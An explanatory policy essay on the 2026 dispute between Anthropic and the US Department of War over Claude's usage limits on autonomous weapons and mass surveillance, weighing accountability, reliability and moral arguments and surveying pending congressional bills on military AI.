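The government's case begins with accountability. Voters can remove a president over a bad war, Congress can refuse to pay for it, and a court martial can try an officer who breaks the law. The public has no comparable power over Amodei. O'Neill (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute (AFPI) in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*, argues that decisions about war belong to "constitutionally accountable officials" and that operational control cannot depend on "a private permission structure".

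The Department of War also cites the risk to its troops, saying on 5 March that it would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command" and "put our warfighters at risk" (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as 'supply chain risk'*). In Thayer's version of this argument, commanders face a risk if a supplier can withhold or alter a critical technology, or attach conditions to it, even if the supplier would never sabotage anything.

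Suppose a base commander uses a model to tell hostile drones from friendly aircraft, but she isn't sure the supplier's terms allow this. She can train her staff on a second system, which takes time and money, or she can do without. If she guesses wrong, people on the base may die. If the companies that supply her radios, satellite links and maps each had their own list of forbidden operations, she would need legal advice even to plan a patrol. This concern is realistic, because Elon Musk's refusal to extend Starlink coverage near Crimea stopped an ally's attack, whether or not he was right to refuse.

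The Department says it doesn't want to do either of the things Anthropic forbade. In a March report carried by Newswav, an official said the Department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. On this view, the restrictions protect nobody and only establish that a company can overrule the government.

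The argument from uncertainty is much stronger against some limits than others. A planner can choose another tool if a ban is fixed and announced in advance, but she has to guess what a vague ban covers or whether an executive will grant an exception by phone. Anthropic's two bans were fixed, and The Vanguard USA reports that, by the company's account, the Department had used Claude under them for about six months before it objected. But Anthropic also proposed granting exceptions by phone, and a word like "mass" can be hard to apply. O'Neill answers that a company's position changes once national security operations depend on it. This objection has some merit, since a condition that does little harm in a pilot project may be dangerous in a war, but the Department knew the conditions when it chose to depend on Claude.

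### What does the developer know, and what does the law miss?

Developers have usually seen their models fail in more ways than any one customer has. Amodei wrote in February that frontier AI was "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", though he thought such weapons might eventually prove critical to national defence. He said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Department to make the technology more reliable, and that the Department had not accepted.

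He objected to mass surveillance on different grounds, calling it "incompatible with democratic values" and saying it was legal only to the extent that the law had not caught up with AI. The government can reply that elected officials should decide when to change the law. That reply assumes the public can find out what officials have decided the law allows.

ACLU and CDT's *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), a court filing by two civil liberties groups, gives reasons to doubt that limiting the government to lawful uses offers enough protection. The National Security Agency collected records of virtually every US phone call for nearly a decade. It relied on a law covering records "relevant" to foreign intelligence investigations, which officials had secretly interpreted to include almost all call records. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, government lawyers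 also secretly approved a programme of wiretapping without warrants. A contract for "all lawful uses" would have offered little protection against either programme, because the government had already declared them lawful.

People who suspect that the government is watching them also find it hard to sue. They must first show that the surveillance probably affected them, and the government can then invoke state secrets. The two groups are advocates and chose their examples to support their case. Congress did end the bulk phone programme, so elected officials were eventually accountable, though only after a leak.

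Developers also rely on the ordinary freedom to choose what to sell. In a brief drafted by the law firm BCLP, the Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation argued that the government's measures threatened the free market as well as free speech. The free-market argument supports refusing to sell much more strongly than it supports selling with restrictions, because the government is equally free to reject the terms.

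Fifteen outside groups or coalitions filed briefs in the D.C. Circuit case, according to Anthropic's petition for rehearing, and AFPI says that its own was the only one supporting the government. The briefs are better evidence of opposition to the sanctions than of support for a developer's right to set limits. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Amicus Brief in Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (2026) supported Anthropic and argued that Congress had defined supply chain risks in technical terms, but it also said that the Department's power over those risks "deserves serious respect". The ACLU and CDT praised Anthropic's limits on surveillance but left autonomous weapons aside.

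### "It doesn't work" and "it's wrong"

A developer may restrict a use because its model would do the job badly, or because it thinks nobody should do the job at all. Asking what would change the developer's mind can show which reason matters. Most of Amodei's February objection to autonomous weapons would disappear if Claude made fewer targeting errors than trained soldiers, but his objection to surveillance would get stronger if Claude became better at compiling files on millions of Americans.

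Neither of Anthropic's limits fits entirely into one category. Amodei also said that autonomous weapons need oversight that doesn't yet exist, and the company told the Department that dropping its limits would contradict its values. Surveillance can also go wrong for technical reasons. The ACLU and CDT count at least 12 people in the United States whom police wrongly arrested after false face recognition matches. Still, the main arguments apply quite differently to the two reasons.

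| Argument | If the model is unreliable | If the use is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Elected officials answer for the use of force | They should decide how much risk to accept, but election doesn't tell them how often the model fails | Strong, if the public can learn about the use |
| Uncertain supply costs lives | Strong against vague or case-by-case limits; a model that fails without warning costs lives too | Strong against vague or case-by-case limits |
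| The developer knows where its model fails | Strong, until better tests contradict it | Irrelevant |
| The law has not caught up | Matters if no law requires adequate testing | Strong for surveillance, especially secret surveillance |
| A seller may decline a sale | Supports refusing the sale | Supports refusing the sale |

The customer can check a claim about reliability, and may know things that the developer doesn't. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reports that in early tests the Maven Smart System correctly identified tanks 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In snow, the system's accuracy fell to 30 per cent. A developer that had never seen the military's winter footage could not have predicted that figure.

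A developer and a government can agree on a system's error rate and still disagree about whether to use it. Suppose a base's automatic missile defence fires at the wrong object once in 50 engagements, while a human crew is too slow to stop half the incoming missiles. A sensible commander might choose the automatic system. The developer's knowledge gives it a good claim to be heard, and arguably a duty to disclose the failures it has found, but the people responsible for the base should decide whether to accept the risk. The developer may still decline to supply a product it thinks will kill the wrong people.

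Knowing how to train Claude doesn't make Amodei a better judge of how much privacy Americans should give up. The government's accountability argument is therefore strongest against moral limits, except where secrecy prevents the public from judging. In those cases, a company's refusal can be a useful check, but it is arbitrary because the company chooses whom to protect. The ACLU and CDT report in their note that Anthropic had not objected to the use of Claude on material collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which can include Americans' messages. People in other countries get even less protection. Rosen points out in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* that neither Anthropic's agreement nor OpenAI's forbids mass surveillance of them.

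The D.C. Circuit's ruling treats reliability limits and moral limits alike, because the majority read the statute without regard to a supplier's reasons. Under that reading, a developer that trains its model to decline a task the model performs badly would apparently be manipulating the product just as much as one that objects to the task on principle. Judge Henderson's dissent would have spared open restrictions of either kind. The reason for a limit matters a great deal in deciding who should have the final say, because officials can answer a reliability objection with test results but not a moral one.

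### The arms maker who does not choose targets

A company that builds missiles for the armed forces has no say in where they land. If AI is another kind of military equipment, its developer should apparently have no say in how it is used either.

Amodei (2026) accepted much of this in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, writing that no private company should take part in operational decisions and that his two exceptions concerned "high-level usage areas". A company with such limits is more like an arms maker that declines to build one class of weapon than one that asks to approve each launch. But Anthropic's proposal to grant exceptions by phone doesn't fit the first description.

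Software sellers, unlike missile makers, have long restricted how customers use their products. Sun Microsystems' licence for Java, a widely used programming language, made users acknowledge that Sun had not designed the language for running nuclear facilities. The limit was based on reliability and gave Sun no role in running power stations. It also did not change the software, so an engineer who ignored the clause got the same program as everyone else.

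An AI model differs from both products because its maker's training choices affect what it refuses to do, which options it puts first and how it interprets an ambiguous threat. Unlike a missile, a model can therefore influence the choice of target, and models are already used close to that decision. Just Security cites a sworn declaration by the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer that a government version of Grok contributed to work in Maven during the Iran war. That work led to strikes on 2,000 targets with more than 2,000 munitions over 96 hours. The passages Just Security quotes do not specify how much Grok affected the selection of targets.

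This difference supports arguments on both sides. The government has more reason to worry about a developer's values than about a missile maker's, since those values may affect the advice an officer receives. The developer also has more reason to care how its product is used, since the product does part of the reasoning. The arms-maker comparison therefore supports keeping executives out of particular operations, but it doesn't show that a developer should set no limits on use.

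An "all lawful uses" clause wouldn't make the model neutral either. It would settle what an analyst may ask, but the developer would still have to decide in training how the model should answer, including whether it should ever refuse. The Department could reasonably require a developer to disclose its deliberate training choices, and could test the model for unintended behavior. That would address the concern about hidden values more directly than deleting two restrictions from a contract.

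### A failure of government?

Rosen, who works on technology policy at Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, thinks contracts are a poor substitute for law and that neither side's terms should have had to set the rules for military AI. She argues that gaps in those rules existed long before the dispute, and that companies tried to fill them with usage policies. OpenAI and the Department negotiated their contract in a hurry, behind closed doors and without oversight from Congress.

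These disputes can also affect people who had no part in the negotiations. Rosen writes that Britain's Ministry of Defence gets Anthropic's models mainly through Palantir, so a dispute over an American contract could disrupt the ministry's systems. Legislation would not prevent every such dispute, but Congress would at least debate the law in public, and it would apply to every supplier.

The rules on autonomous weapons illustrate the problem because they are mostly Department policy. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) complained to Congress that Directive 3000.09 doesn't define "appropriate levels of human judgment" and that officials can rewrite it without a vote. President Trump ordered such a rewrite on 5 June, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026).

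### What the 2026 bills would settle

Several senators introduced bills after the dispute. They are mainly trying to pass their proposals through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defence policy bill that Congress passes every year. Each chamber has its own version. The table shows what each proposal would settle by law instead of leaving to negotiation between a supplier and the Department.

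| Proposal | What it would take out of negotiation | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Guardrails Act (Slotkin, March) | Nuclear launch by AI; autonomous killing without human judgement; some domestic spying | Introduced |
| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act (Gillibrand, June) | Nuclear launch and targeting by AI; domestic surveillance; most fully autonomous weapons | Introduced; Gillibrand planned to offer parts as NDAA amendments |
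| Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act (Schiff) | A human commander's final say over autonomous weapons; some surveillance and nuclear uses | Introduced |
| Senate NDAA | Minimum human control over autonomous weapons; nuclear launch by AI | Committee finished its draft on 10 June; the full Senate blocked debate on 14 July |
| House NDAA | Reporting of AI failures; possibly some rights in suppliers' software | House passed it on 22 July |
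| S. 5601 (Banks and Gillibrand, September) | Security reporting by large AI suppliers | In committee |

The Senate committee's text is the most developed attempt to define human control. Liang reports that it would require operators to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control, and would require the system to record how it selected targets. The text also requires realistic testing. It probably wouldn't ban a drone that chooses its own targets while an operator watches and can stop it. Anthropic's policy did ban such a drone, so a developer that wanted the stricter rule would still have to negotiate for it.

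The rules may also cover software that only advises people. Clark, an analyst at the Hudson Institute think tank, told Air & Space Forces Magazine (*Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*) that the Department would need "some kind of governance" for the systems it used to plan strikes on Iran. Such governance would cover much more of what frontier models do now than a rule about autonomous weapons alone.

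Slotkin's bill would set a public standard for reliability. According to Just Security, the Department would have to show that an AI system involved in the use of force makes no more errors than trained human operators. Officials could then use test results to decide whether a system is reliable enough, a question that Anthropic and the Department had to argue about as parties to a contract.

The proposals seem weaker on surveillance. MeriTalk reports that Schiff's bill would stop the Department from using AI to acquire personal data "in violation of federal privacy protections". If existing law lets an agency buy Americans' location records, that ban might not cover the purchases. Responsible Statecraft says Slotkin's bill would forbid spying on people in the United States without a legal reason, which may leave the same gap. Liang finds the Senate committee's text less specific about domestic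 surveillance than the other Democratic proposals. Congress could therefore settle much of the dispute over weapons while leaving the use of purchased data largely unresolved.

House and Senate proposals for the FY2027 NDAA deal with suppliers more directly. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, reports that the House bill would give the government broad rights to use software for its own purposes, including software from subcontractors, unless someone proves that other terms should apply. The Senate version covers only noncommercial products. If the House wording applied to commercial AI models, it could override part of a usage policy, though a developer that had funded its own model might well qualify for the exception.

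The other proposal, S. 5601, concerns security instead of permitted uses. According to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026), it would apply to companies with Department AI contracts totaling at least $100 million that have either spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years or use a model from a company that has. These companies would have to report how they prevent model theft and tampering, and notify the Department within 72 hours of any acute national security risk. The bill would give officials regular information about the sabotage they said they feared from Anthropic, but it would give developers no information about how the Department uses their models.

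If Congress banned a use, the ban would apply to every supplier, and an "all lawful uses" clause would no longer permit that use. A law allowing a use would strengthen the government's claim that elected officials had made the decision, but a developer could still decline to sell for that purpose unless Congress also took away its freedom to refuse.

None of these proposals had become law by mid-November. The House passed its NDAA by 219 votes to 206, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*, but Senate Democrats had already blocked debate on the Senate version over the Iran war and the size of the budget. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reports that the two chambers still had to negotiate a joint text after the November elections, in which Democrats won control of both. Senator Tim Kaine said he expected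 Congress to settle the NDAA and defence spending together, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*.

Any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress meets in January will lapse and must be reintroduced. Democrats introduced most of the limits on military AI, so those limits may do better in the new Congress, but they would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Trump has shown little interest in new AI rules. When senators discussed a broader bill on catastrophic AI risks in September, he said existing powers were adequate, according to Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026).
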